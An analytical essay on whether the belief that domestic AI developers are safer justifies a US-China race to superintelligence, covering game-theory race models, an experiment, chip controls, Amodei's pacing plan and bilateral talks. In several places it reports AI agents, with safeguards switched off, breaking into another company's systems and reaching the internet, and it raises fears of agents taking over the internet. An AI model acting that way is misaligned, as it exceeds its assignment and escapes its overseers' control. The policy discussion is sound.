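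Developers' good intentions have also weakened under competition. In the 2015 email, Altman wrote that the new laboratory would obviously support all regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, saying it preferred federal rules. Anthropic finished a version of Claude in 2022 and delayed its release, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race, but by 2026 it was building models whose hacking ability alarmed governments.

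A careful new company can still make the world less safe if it makes its competitors hurry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed to bring out a competing product. Newcomers can also improve their competitors' behaviour. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. Nobody knows which effect was larger. In their argument, the founders compared their own company with one rival and said little about how their arrival would affect everyone else.

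The comparison with countries is imperfect, because America did not have to enter the AI race as a newcomer, and because one government could regulate all four companies, while no authority can regulate both America and China. But the companies' history is the closest thing to a test of the better-us-than-them argument in AI, and it ended with four developers at or near the frontier instead of one.

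### Whose AI do people trust?

Pollsters usually ask about trust in AI or in regulators, and seldom ask people to compare American and Chinese developers. The public relations firm Edelman found in 2025 that 72 per cent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. Chinese respondents were probably thinking mostly of Chinese products, so the high Chinese figure may partly reflect trust in domestic AI. It may also reflect reluctance to criticise something the government promotes.

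A Pew Research Center survey published in October 2025 asked people in 25 countries, not including China, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median shares were 55 per cent for their own country, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. This suggests that people tend to favour their own country, but only 44 per cent of Americans trusted theirs, so the American public seems less partial than most.

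Foreigners' preference for America over China was fairly small, at 10 points. It also reflects public opinion of the two governments, and few respondents could have compared the countries' safety tests.

### Testing one's own belief

A simple test for national bias is to swap the countries' names. During an internal hacking test at OpenAI, the company's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had switched off the agents' safeguards, and one of its teams had noticed weeks earlier that its models were reaching the internet. If a Shanghai company's agents had broken into an American firm in the same way, many Americans would call it proof that Chinese developers are reckless. They should count the OpenAI incident just as heavily against American developers.

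A Chinese official can apply the same check to DeepSeek, which released a new model that was still vulnerable to a publicly known jailbreak. The official would probably have called OpenAI negligent for doing that.

Someone who swaps the names can still reach a different verdict, since the two countries may differ, but has to say which fact justifies the difference. "American courts can stop the government from abusing this" is a good reason in an argument about surveillance, but a poor one for judging whether engineers secured a test environment.

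Researchers could measure national bias by giving two groups of reviewers the same incident report, changing only the country named, and comparing their ratings. A 2002 experiment in Israel used this method. Israeli Jews thought less of an Israeli government peace plan when they believed Palestinians had written it. A study of AI incidents would need obscure or disguised cases, because experts would recognise a well-known one such as the attack on Hugging Face.

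People who hold this belief can also check it by writing down, before the evidence arrives, what would change their minds. An American who believes domestic developers are safer might decide to believe it less if a leading Chinese company shelved a finished model after its own tests, or if American companies stopped letting outsiders test their models. The same person might believe it more if a Chinese company turned out to have hidden a serious escape by one of its models. Without such a list, any news can seem to confirm the belief, because the person can take a report of an accident in China as evidence of carelessness and the absence of reports as evidence of hiding something.

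Finally, people from third countries can estimate the risks. They should include citizens of countries that are not close allies of either side, since the Canadian students had a double standard too. Nearly all the AI Safety Index's reviewers work at Western institutions, so it does not yet provide this kind of check. Reviewers would also need technical knowledge and should disclose any funding from AI companies.

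Both sides will probably call such reviewers biased. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, by Vallone, Ross and Lepper, found that pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers who watched the same television coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre each thought it was slanted against their own side. American and Chinese analysts should therefore agree on the reviewers and the questions before anyone sees the results.

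They can then run the break-even test with the outsiders' estimates as well as their own. If an American puts the risks at 10 and 15 per cent but outsiders put them at 12 and 13, the break-even added risk for someone who cares only about catastrophe falls from 0.75 points to 0.15. An American who still wants to race would need a good reason to think the outsiders are wrong or an argument based on the two governments' values.

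## How the belief pushes rivals to race

People who argue "better us than them" usually treat the rival's speed as something they have to respond to, but the rival also responds to theirs. If America hurries because it thinks Chinese developers are careless, China may hurry in response, and both countries could have less time to make their systems safe.

### The loop, step by step

1. Officials in the home country decide that their developers are safer, or their government better, so they should build the technology first.
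2. They drop rules that slow their own companies and deny the rival chips.
3. The rival's officials see these actions but cannot see the motives. They conclude that the home side wants to dominate them.
4. They decide that they cannot afford to lose, and they speed up.
5. The lead shrinks. Officials in the home country take the rival's new effort as proof that it was racing all along, and they go back to step 2.

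Suppose American developers would build superintelligence in 24 months and Chinese developers in 31. If the Americans race and cut their time to 18 months while the Chinese carry on as before, the lead grows from seven months to 13. But if the Chinese react by cutting their own time to 22 months, the lead falls to four, and the Americans have also lost six months they could have spent on safety. These numbers are invented, but racing always shrinks the lead when the rival reacts by cutting more time than the leader did.

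A smaller lead can make developers less careful. Anthropic's current policy makes this link explicit, since it no longer commits the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead.

The loop can break at several points. Officials in Beijing might not read American policy as a bid for dominance, or they might read it that way but lack the chips to go faster. But American officials have not made the reassuring interpretation easy. In a September 2026 statement that Rendall and colleagues quote, Trump said, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". Americans would probably feel threatened if Xi Jinping said the same about them.

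### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that arms itself for protection often makes its neighbours less secure, so they arm too, and everyone can end up in more danger even if no state wants to attack another.

Jervis argued that two things determine how bad the security dilemma is. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. If it is, a state that waits may lose everything, so it has to react to even small changes in a rival's strength. The other is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress cannot be used to invade, so building one alarms the neighbours much less than building tanks does. The dilemma is most dangerous when attackers have the advantage and states cannot tell the two kinds of weapon apart.

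AI may be close to that case. The same data centre can train a model to design medicines or to break into power stations, and a model that finds software flaws can help a defender fix them or an attacker exploit them. Satellite photos of the data centre can't show what the model inside will do.

It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it could locate a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence so good that the other side's nuclear weapons became useless. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence designed them. But a government can act on these fears even if they are mistaken. China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, so its leaders have more reason to worry that a breakthrough could disarm them.

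Rendall and colleagues apply the security dilemma to superintelligence. They argue that the mere possibility of one country taking over the world could set off an arms race, and that China may feel compelled to join if Americans keep saying the race has already started. On their account, China would be responding to US behaviour that Americans see as a response to China.

Being sure of one's own good intentions can make this worse. In an earlier book, Jervis observed that leaders who know they mean no harm tend to assume their rivals know it too, and so see no innocent reason for those rivals to arm. An American who believes that an American victory would be good for everyone may struggle to see why a reasonable Chinese official would try to prevent one.

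The same book explains why the dilemma does not settle the argument. Threats make a frightened rival more dangerous, while reassurance helps. But reassurance encourages a rival that wants to dominate, as Hitler did, and only strength will stop it. Officials seldom know which kind of rival they face, and an arms build-up looks much the same in both cases.

### A model of careless winners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a mathematical game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, defined as how quickly it could build AI if it took no precautions. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins.

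The winner's safety level, s, is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks another team's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity is the same quantity as v in the break-even test, which measures how bad it would be if the rival won the race with safe AI. So the more strongly people believe that the rival's government would misuse its power, the higher their enmity.

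Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.1 ahead, and enmity is 0.2. If the leader chooses perfect safety, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.9. The follower does so because its expected score is then almost 0.9, compared with 0.8 if the leader wins safely. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.5. The follower would then need a safety level just below 0.4 to win, which would give it an expected score just below 0.4. It can expect 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8) by letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by undercutting.

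In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model gives both teams the same enmity, but in this version the follower's enmity, not the leader's, limits how cautious the leader can be. If American policy makes Chinese officials more afraid of an American victory, American developers have to take more risks to stay ahead, whatever they think of China.

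Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. Each team then chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. In this case, a team's own enmity directly lowers the safety it chooses, because it will risk more to avoid losing.

When μ is larger, skill matters more and skimping on safety matters less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, explains that firms then probably have to give up a smaller proportion of their score to be equally safe.

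The modellers were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.6, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if nobody knows anything about capabilities, and averages 67 per cent if everyone knows everything. A leader who can see that a competitor is close behind knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead. By this logic, benchmarks that show how close Chinese models are to American ones could increase the pressure to hurry.

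Adding teams also raises the danger, because the best two are likely to be closer together. With four teams instead of two, the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent without information and to an average of 80 per cent with it. America has several leading laboratories, so part of this danger would remain even if China dropped out, though enmity between American companies is presumably lower.

### When the rival seems careless

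Enmity represents the belief that the rival's government is worse. The model can also show what happens when people believe the rival's developers are careless.

A home team that cares only about avoiding disaster has an enmity of 0. If neither team knows its capability and μ is still 0.6, the home team's best choice is a safety level 0.2 above the level it expects from its rival. If it expects 0.8, it chooses perfect safety. If it expects 0.5, it chooses 0.7, because winning with some risk seems better than letting a reckless team win. This raises its own chance of causing a disaster from zero to 30 per cent. It still plans to be safer than its rival, so it can continue to see itself as the careful team.

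If the rival really is as careless as the domestic developer believes, cutting back on safety is a sensible decision. But if national bias makes the rival look worse than it is, the domestic developer has added risk needlessly. A rival that notices may then cut back on safety too.

The model is useful for showing which way each factor pushes, but its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that careful work always costs speed. Each team also chooses its safety level only once and cannot buy more chips or negotiate.

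### Which payoffs make restraint stable

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, then change three of its four scores. Only the ranking of the scores is supposed to matter.

| What happens | Score on the pro-racing view | Score after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| A country races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
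| A country holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The score for a race between the two countries falls from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. The score for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner might not get a decisive strategic advantage. The score for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because cooperation would help both countries deal with the risks and could ease military tension.

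In the original version, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by racing, which scores 4, than by holding back, which scores 3. In the revised version, it scores 5 by holding back and only 3 by racing. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither country gains by abandoning it. But a mutual race is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

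Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's that Jervis also used. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each wants to stay if the other will. So each country's choice depends mostly on how confident it is that the other will hold back. With the revised scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. Race talk lowers that confidence, so predicting that China will race can make China more likely to do so.

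The argument depends mainly on the increase in the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. After the first two changes, mutual restraint and racing alone both score 3, so a country still never does worse by racing, and does better if its rival races. Restraint becomes the better choice only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the benefits of cooperation, which depend on the two countries being able to reach an agreement and check that it is being kept. A supporter of racing who doubts that they could do this can accept everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about catastrophe and still want to race.

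On the other hand, they may have set the score for holding back alone too low by leaving it at 0. Coming second is less terrible if a lead is unlikely to let the winner dominate everyone. If the score were 1, a country would lose nothing by holding back, even if its rival raced.

### An experiment with 338 players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what people did when they played such a race for money. The researchers recruited players online and paired them as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the opening round.

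In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. A player who chose it against a Safe opponent earned 2.4 points while the opponent earned 0.6. Two Unsafe players earned 2 points each and two Safe players 1 each. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The company that was ahead when the game ended won 100 points, worth £2.

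A player who won after choosing Unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, the same as those facing 60 per cent. How much risk players accepted in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. A group facing only 10 per cent, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a small to moderate difference.

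The opponent's behaviour seemed to matter more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 per cent of the time. This fits the loop, since each player tended to take more risks after the other had. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. In another analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

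The experiment gives some support to the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness, but much less to the idea in the paper's title, that falling behind makes them reckless. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

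This game leaves out most of what makes the AI race dangerous. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt the rival. The players had no nationality or history of conflict, and they could not negotiate. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without a rival. Strangers playing for £2 also have little in common with a government that has advisers and a nuclear arsenal. The Future of Life Institute helped to fund the work.

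A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), had frontier language models play the game and extended it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme policies than people did. That would matter if governments relied on AI for strategic advice, but it is weak evidence of what human officials would do.

### Has the loop started?

The clearest case so far is chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". The next month, Washington restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". Beijing set up a new state chip fund of about $47 billion in May 2024, and that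 December it banned exports to America of gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips.

This looks like one full cycle of the loop, in which a restriction is seen as hostile and met with a response. But China had wanted its own advanced chip industry for years before 2022 and would have spent a lot on it anyway. The response also concerned chips, and does not show that Beijing had decided to race to superintelligence.

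In early 2026, Beijing advised its companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which fits the same pattern. A government that feared America might cut it off again had a good reason to protect its own chipmakers, even if that slowed its AI companies. China seems to have responded to American pressure mainly by trying to depend less on America.

Americans have reacted to China in the same way. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. A private company made R1 and let anyone download it, but many Americans treated its release as a move by a rival state.

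*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a version of the loop in which governments abandon safety rules because they fear each other. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, gives several American examples. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The ban never became law. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris the same year that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry.

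The Chinese half of this loop is harder to find. Beijing has kept its registration requirement and added other rules. So far America, which claims to be more careful, has done most of the deregulating. If that continues, the loop will mainly reduce safety in America.

Abiri also points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. The loop would narrow the gap, but distillation and better Chinese engineering could have narrowed it without any new fear of America. Most measurements from 2026 do not show the gap shrinking further.

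In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three signs that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing fairly little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the best models. The third sign is now less certain, because the Chinese government has proposed export licences for the country's most advanced models. Chinese officials may want the licences for safety, but an American who already expects a race could just as easily see them as a sign of one.

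### Would a large lead stop the race?

Supporters of racing can reply that the trouble comes from a small lead. A follower seven months behind may think it can win, but one three years behind has little to gain from hurrying and might prefer to negotiate. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go better when America is far ahead, and Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the same idea.

Economic theory partly supports this. In some models of patent races, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader can then slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can also choose perfect safety if its lead is at least as large as the follower's enmity. If safety measures delay the leader by only a few days or weeks, as Alexander's estimate of the delay from current rules suggests, even today's lead is more than enough to cover the delay. A large lead would matter if making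 superintelligence safe took a year or more.

But an effort to increase the lead can also increase enmity. If America doubles its lead from 0.1 to 0.2, but its methods raise China's enmity from 0.2 to 0.5, America's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Safety improves only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does, and export controls or talk of dominance could easily affect both.

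A company that loses a patent race can make something else, but a government that expects another country to dominate it cannot simply leave the race. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments in which people in contests often took bigger risks when they had little chance of winning. A country that is behind can also do things other than try to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies' security is probably too weak to stop a determined government from stealing a model, and that a desperate rival might sabotage data centres or even attack them with missiles. Rendall and colleagues add that a country losing ground might hand decisions about launching nuclear weapons to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

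Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. If each country knows that its rivals would disable any project that seemed about to produce superintelligence, none of them will start one. They call this mutually assured AI malfunction. On this view, a large lead would provoke an attack rather than make the follower give up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the arrangement would last, because it works only if every government believes in it. Also, if data centres became well protected against hackers, missiles might be the only threat left.

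The Cold War offers a few real tests of how a rival responds to a lead. In 1946 America was the only country with atomic bombs. It offered to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused the terms and tested its own bomb three years later. In the early 1960s America had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviets, who responded by building until they had more. Talks on limiting these weapons began in 1969, as the two sides drew level, and produced an agreement in 1972.

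The 1980s are a better example for supporters of a large lead. The Soviet economy was falling further behind in computing, and in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles. Historians disagree about how much of that decision was due to American technology and how much to Gorbachev himself. Even if the technology mattered a lot, the Soviet Union had by then spent four decades trying to keep up.

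The chip dispute is the closest test in AI of whether a large lead persuades a rival to stop trying. America has an enormous advantage in making chips, yet China has kept spending to build its own industry. A large lead may still slow China down, which could give American developers more time, but the evidence that it would persuade China to stop is much weaker.

A follower would also have to trust the leader's offer. If America had a decisive strategic advantage, nothing would force it to keep the promises in Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, and a later president could break them. Chinese officials might reasonably decide to keep racing until they were strong enough to enforce a deal.

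## Choosing a policy when the belief is only partly supported

A mother who drives more carefully than her neighbour has a good reason to take both families' children to school. If the neighbour will take them whenever she is late, she may also have a reason to hurry, but the faster she drives, the smaller her safety advantage becomes.

The belief that domestic developers are safer gives only limited support for racing. It is a reason to want them in front, but it doesn't settle how to keep them there. Their government could tell them to hurry, but it could also slow the rival down, help the rival become more careful, or agree with the rival that neither will hurry.

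The evidence for the belief is also mixed. American models resist misuse better than Chinese ones, but there is little reason to think American companies are better at keeping AI under control. Someone who has to choose a policy now should prefer one that still works if the doubtful parts of the belief turn out to be false.

### Four policies

| Policy | What has to be true | Does it need safer developers at home? | How it fails |
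|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for dominance | A lead can become decisive, the rival cannot stop or match it, and a home victory is worth the added risk | Yes, by a wide margin, unless the case rests on government values | The rival speeds up or attacks, developers lose control, or the winner abuses its power |
| Keeping a lead and spending it on safety | The lead is long enough for the work, and the leading company will stop to do it | It needs developers who will stop when stopping is costly | The company uses the time to build its next model, or a competitor at home overtakes it |
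| Pacing at home while restricting the rival's chips | Computing power largely determines the rival's speed, and the controls hold | No | The rival smuggles, copies or steals what it needs, builds its own chips, or refuses to negotiate |
| Mutual limits with verification | Both governments fear a race more than they want to win one, and each can catch cheating in time | No | One side cheats, both keep building while talks drag on, or a third country carries on |

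The case for racing depends most on this belief and requires the widest gap in safety between American and Chinese developers. Pacing and mutual limits would make sense even if developers in both countries were equally careless.

Using the American lead to slow down is difficult because no single company holds it. A company that pauses development for six months may still be ahead of China when it resumes, but other American companies could pass it within weeks. The policy therefore needs a law or an agreement that makes them all slow down together.

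Restricting chips could offset some of that slowdown. The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting foreign data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules against such rentals. If America completely stopped both the renting and the smuggling, China would lose about 40 per cent of its expected computing power. At a little over three months of lead for each doubling of computing power, that would add about two and a half months to America's lead. Real enforcement would achieve less, and Chinese chipmakers might fill part of the gap.

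Beijing said the new rules broke understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. But Trump and Xi met three days after the rules came out, and on 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony. So far, America has been able to restrict chips and negotiate at the same time. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said his government was being patient but still had "many options".

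### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. It assumes for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. It then describes three dangers that follow from these assumptions.

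The first is war. A government that understood all this would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The government might not understand the danger, which contradicts their assumption. It might not know about the project, which is unlikely because the project would be enormous. Or it might expect to win, but that would mean the race is close and America could lose.

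The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. It would give its owner a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to keep up, and control is likely to be hardest when growth is that fast.

The third danger is to democracy at home, because the few people in charge of such a system could use it against their fellow citizens. A country has to survive all three dangers to win. If, hypothetically, it had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving all three would be only about half.

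Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments would rather restrain themselves together than race, and would race only if they expected others to.

The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is that their assumptions may be true of Chinese companies but not of the Chinese government. Several of the companies want to build AGI, while Beijing has shown few signs of expecting a decisive advantage from it. If so, Americans have a reason to stay ahead of the companies, and Beijing has no reason to attack an American project. But a public campaign for dominance could easily alarm Beijing and give it one. The reply is therefore a better argument for a quiet lead than for a race. Katzke and Futerman partly agree, since they say a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

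Their case for verification is weaker. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, as weapons programmes were when inspections worked. But the companies now closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public. An inspector might not be able to tell a secret weapons project from a company training next year's coding assistant, because the same model could be used for both.

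### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked his own industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their failures. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

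By pacing, he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model and that outsiders confirm it. He does not want them to stop training. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
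2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with Amodei (Smith, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, 2026). Altman also promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

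The first step would not slow anyone down, since Anthropic could give evaluators everything Amodei describes and still train its next model as fast as before. The second step would slow development, but Anthropic cannot take it alone. An agreement between competitors to hold back could break competition law, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. That support may be hard to get, because Trump has said that America opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence.

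### Does the plan give away the lead?

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sees two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first or owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and says Amodei's plan threatens both. He thinks China already leads in open models, and notes that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Inspectors and recall powers are poorly suited to open-weight models because anyone can copy them.

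Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its weights are public, which is a reason to test the most dangerous models before publishing them. American companies could still release weaker ones. Downloads are evidence of commercial influence, which is different from the ability to build superintelligence.

His other objection is more serious, because the second step would bind only American companies, not Chinese ones. Amodei says pacing would not sacrifice the American lead and that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Achieving both would be hard with a lead of six to nine months.

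In the earlier example, an American model due on 1 January 2027 has a seven-month lead. If the Americans delay it by a year and Chinese developers can work independently, the Chinese reach the same level five months before them. If the Chinese depend on copying, they need until February 2028 to get there alone, and the Americans finish one month ahead. If the delay is two years, the Chinese are first in both cases, by at least 11 months. Better chip controls would add a couple of months to the American lead, which is not nearly enough to change that.

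America could spend a few more weeks or months on testing without losing its current lead, and Parrack argues that its advantage in computing power would make up for some of the lost research time. But a pause as long as the one Amodei hopes for would probably require America to give up its research lead or persuade China to slow down too. That makes his third step the most important part of the plan.

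### Can the author of an "eternal 1991" negotiate with Beijing?

Amodei's earlier writing may make that step harder. Katzke and Futerman cite his calls for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" as clear reasons for China and Russia to fear for their security. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Amodei hopes the Communist Party will fall as the Soviet Union did in 1991.

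His company, Anthropic, writes in the same way. It warned of an "authoritarian triumph" in its paper on 2028. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Party close the gap. He also said that Anthropic had cut off majority Chinese-owned companies worldwide. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for warning of AI's "unimaginable power" while helping one country get it first.

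Governments can reach agreements despite harsh language. American presidents signed arms treaties with a Soviet government they openly despised, and Beijing agreed to talks on AI about two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared. The aim behind the language is a bigger obstacle, because China has little reason to accept limits if it thinks America will use the time to prepare for the Party's defeat. Amodei could reduce that fear by saying what the coalition would never do to China, even from a position of strength.

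Another complaint is that the second step leaves out other countries besides China. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to Amodei's earlier writing, calls for a United Nations process on verification in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. A larger group would take longer to agree, but Beijing might trust its inspectors more than American ones.

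### The US-China dialogue

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first session that month, and the governments set the next for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese outlet UDN.

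Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, Global Times, 2026). Trump afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both men wanted "moderate regulations" (Frudd, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times, 2026).

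The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the two governments left the new agreement out of their written statements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

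The incident channel also needs rules that neither country has fully established. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. American companies have no general federal duty to report such incidents, so Washington might learn too late that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese network.

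None of this limits how fast either country builds AI. Bessent said in the same interview that America "must stay ahead". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship currently allows.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri proposes that the Chinese and American governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. China already makes companies register services they offer to the public, and America already has an institute that can test for dangerous abilities, so each could borrow from the other. Each could also partly check the other's compliance without inspectors, by seeing whether its new models came with published tests. A rule about release would not cover accidents during development, including the attack on Hugging Face.

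### What would make a promise credible

Many supporters of an American lead in AI say it would allow more time for safety work. Outsiders should believe that promise only if they could tell whether it had been broken.

The promise should state what would trigger it. "We will slow down if the risks become serious" lets a company decide afterwards what counts as serious. A better promise would be to stop training any model that attacks systems outside its assignment in more than 1 per cent of simulated runs. Under that hypothetical rule, OpenAI would have had to stop work on GPT-6 Astra, which far exceeded the limit when the UK AI Security Institute tested it without its hacking filters. A company that will pause only when it has a "significant lead" should say how many months that means and who will measure them. Otherwise, because estimates of the American lead vary so much, the company could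 always choose one that let it continue.

Outside evaluators must be able to confirm whether the company has reached the trigger and whether it then slowed down. They need to see training runs as well as finished models, and to publish unfavourable findings without the company's approval. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to a public regulator that can punish the bank, while METR is a private organisation that a company could ask to leave. Even official supervisors can be too gentle. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had failed to make Silicon Valley Bank fix its problems quickly enough before it collapsed in 2023.

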